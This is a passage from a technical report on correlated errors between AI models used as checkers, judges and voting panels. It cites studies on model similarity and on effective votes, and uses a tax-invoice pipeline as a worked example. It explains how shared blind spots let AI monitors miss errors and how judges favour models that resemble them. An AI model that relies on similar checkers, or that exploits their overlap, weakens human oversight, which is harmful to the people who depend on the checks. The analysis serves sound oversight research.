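Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. Accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Two highly accurate models from different companies may therefore be less effective as checks on each other than their separate origins suggest.

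This measure is useful for a checker that solves the problem again and compares answers, because such a checker misses an error only when it gives the same wrong answer. The measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong on the same question.

A measure called CAPA, from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, covers both kinds of overlap. It compares how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

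$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 81 per cent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer 0.3 per cent of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.813. If the models actually agree on 90 per cent of questions, CAPA is 0.46. Zero would mean that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 that they always agree. (The example is illustrative. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.)

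Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and after controlling for accuracy it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 per cent right compared with 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

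In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues worry that as errors become harder to spot, people will rely more on AI checkers, whose own errors will increasingly overlap with those of the models they check. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and models that are now old.

### Whether another developer's model is independent

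Chen compared newer models, and the results make a rough calculation possible. Suppose a step and its checker each solve the problem and are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, both are wrong in $0.01 + 0.09\rho$ of cases. (The correlations below are Chen's, and the last column is illustrative.)

| Checker | Correlation of errors | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
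| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Model from another developer | 0.46 | 5.1% |
| Another model from the same developer | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| The same model again | 0.80 | 8.2% |

Changing the model removes a good part of the overlap, but changing the developer as well removes little more, and the steps are still far from independent. On a harder set of questions, the difference made by changing developer was even smaller (0.40 for models from the same developer and 0.38 for models from different developers). The 0.80 figure comes from a separate test, in which different models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42.

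Chen also found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2 per cent), so no vote among them could have found those answers. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail together on only about 2 per cent of problems, so a designer who wants to know how often a whole group will fail has to count those failures directly.

The form of the question mattered too. On multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had the models write their own answers, every model failed the same ten. Steps that write free text may therefore share more errors than steps that choose from a list. The evidence comes from a single-author company preprint and rests on small counts.

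Panels of judges show a similar loss of independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

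Human annotators did better on the same scale, with values from 4.0 to 5.8. But the correct labels were majority votes of 100 people, so a model counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with most of them on an ambiguous item.

A high correlation can also mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Each error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

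Some evidence suggests that mixing models still helps. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared two ways of choosing between candidate answers. Using agreement among models from different developers worked better than having the model that wrote the answers judge them on all seven benchmarks. With a panel of leading models, the advantage ranged from 2 to 27 points. Part of that advantage may come from consulting several models instead of one.

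In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. They compared the gain from majority voting with the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of five programs achieved 44 per cent of the possible gain overall, but groups from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. Giving a checker a differently worded prompt is therefore a weak substitute for giving it another model.

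### Changing a model that several steps share

Shared weights also complicate repairs. If a designer rewrites the classification step's prompt, the change can affect the other steps only through the records. But if the designer retrains or replaces the model to improve classification, every step that runs on it changes.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) summarizes a similar difficulty as "changing anything changes everything". The phrase mainly refers to how changing one input of a trained model alters the influence of all the others.

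A calculation with the tax task shows how a good update can fail to help. Suppose a new model raises accuracy on the reverse charge step to 0.90 but lowers accuracy on each of the other steps by three percentage points. The new model's figures are illustrative, and the old model's accuracies follow from Santos's counts for five workers.

| Step | Old model | New model | New model for reverse charge only |
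|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Jurisdiction | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Rate lookup | 0.995 | 0.965 | 0.995 |
| Exemption check | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Reverse charge | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Whole task | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

A designer who tested only the reverse-charge step would report that its errors had halved, although customers would get as many wrong bills as before. Using the new model for that step alone gives the full benefit, but the company then has to pay for and test two models. Providers also retire old models, so this may work only temporarily.

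Updates can change the checker as well. Suppose the step's error rate stays at 10 per cent but the checker now misses 80 per cent of those errors instead of 60. The checker flags 2 per cent of records instead of 4, so the pipeline appears to make half as many mistakes, while undetected errors rise from 6 to 8 per cent of records. Undetected errors can rise even when the step improves. If its error rate falls to 8 per cent and the checker misses 80 per cent of those errors, 6.4 per cent of records have an undetected error, up from 6. Sculley and colleagues similarly warn that improving one model in a combination can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors overlap more with those of the other models.

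To notice such changes, a designer needs a fixed set of cases with known answers for every step and for the checker, including cases that the old model got right. An update that made a model stop asking questions, as happened with one of Zavattari and colleagues' agents, would affect every step that uses the model and sometimes needs to ask for missing information.

Designers who run an open model themselves can also train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and load it for a single step. Like a new prompt, the adapter applies only to that step, but the step still shares most of its weights with the others.

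### Choosing a check that fails differently

Using a different model for the checker is probably the easiest remedy, but a weaker model can cancel out the benefit. (The figures below are illustrative.)

| Who does the step and who checks it | Step is wrong | Checker misses | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong model does both | 10% | 60% | 6.0% |
| A strong model does the step, an equally strong one checks it | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
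| A weaker model does the step, a strong one checks it | 18% | 35% | 6.3% |

Chen found the same problem with majority votes. Across all groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate on hard questions than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted the strongest one. When the members were about equally accurate, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points. A weak checker also raises false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because they mark down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

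Extra calls can be hard to justify when the gains are small. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, combining five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91 but took about five times as much work as writing one.

A designer can also keep the same model and ask it a narrower question. In MirageCheck, a method built by Jin and colleagues, the model first answers again without seeing the proposed answer. If the two answers differ, the method turns the difference into a question about something visible in the image. A fresh call answers that question without seeing either answer, and the result decides whether the proposed answer stands. MirageCheck accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative that worked without seeing the proposed answer.

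For the manuals, the narrow question could be "Does the supplier ship an object to the customer?" The model may answer this correctly even if it tends to label the line as training. But MirageCheck works only when the second answer differs from the first, and often the two are the same. The method also takes several calls per record.

Ordinary code doesn't share the model's misreadings, although if the same model writes the code, it may build its own misunderstanding into the rules. A deterministic checker, which always gives the same result for the same input, could look up each invoice line in the supplier's product catalogue and flag any physical product that the step had labelled a service. Unlike a format check, this compares the record with facts from outside the pipeline. The checker takes almost no compute to run, but somebody has to write it and keep the catalogue up to date.

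If the catalogue check catches half of the errors that the model checker missed, undetected errors fall from 6 to 3 per cent. The designer should measure this catch rate on errors the model checker missed, because a check that mostly catches the same easy mistakes adds little.

A checker also tends to repeat its mistakes when a step is retried. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a checker's mistakes on eight answers by one small model to the same maths question. The eight were equivalent to only 1.7 independent samples. The mistakes were nearly independent when answers differed only in formatting, such as units, but much more alike for fractions, intervals and other answers with complicated structure. If a checker wrongly rejects a correct fraction, it will probably reject the next attempt too.

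People are the most expensive check, so designers often send them only the cases on which models disagree. This misses the errors that models share. In Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label. Reviewers who looked at every disagreement would have read 681 items without seeing any of the 29. (These counts are a calculation from the published figures.)

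Reviewers therefore need to see some of the cases on which the models agree. If 6 per cent of the tax records have an undetected error and the checker accepts every correct record, about one accepted record in 16 is wrong. A random sample of 47 accepted records then has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. If the reviewer notices only 40 per cent of errors, the sample has to grow to 119 for the same chance of finding one. (These figures are illustrative.)

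Once reviewers have found a few shared errors, they can look for a pattern and sample more of the outputs that fit it. On the items that all of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the mistakes were calling something a contradiction when it wasn't. If the tax model tends to mistake goods for services, reviewers could read more of the lines it labels as training, including those that every checker has approved.
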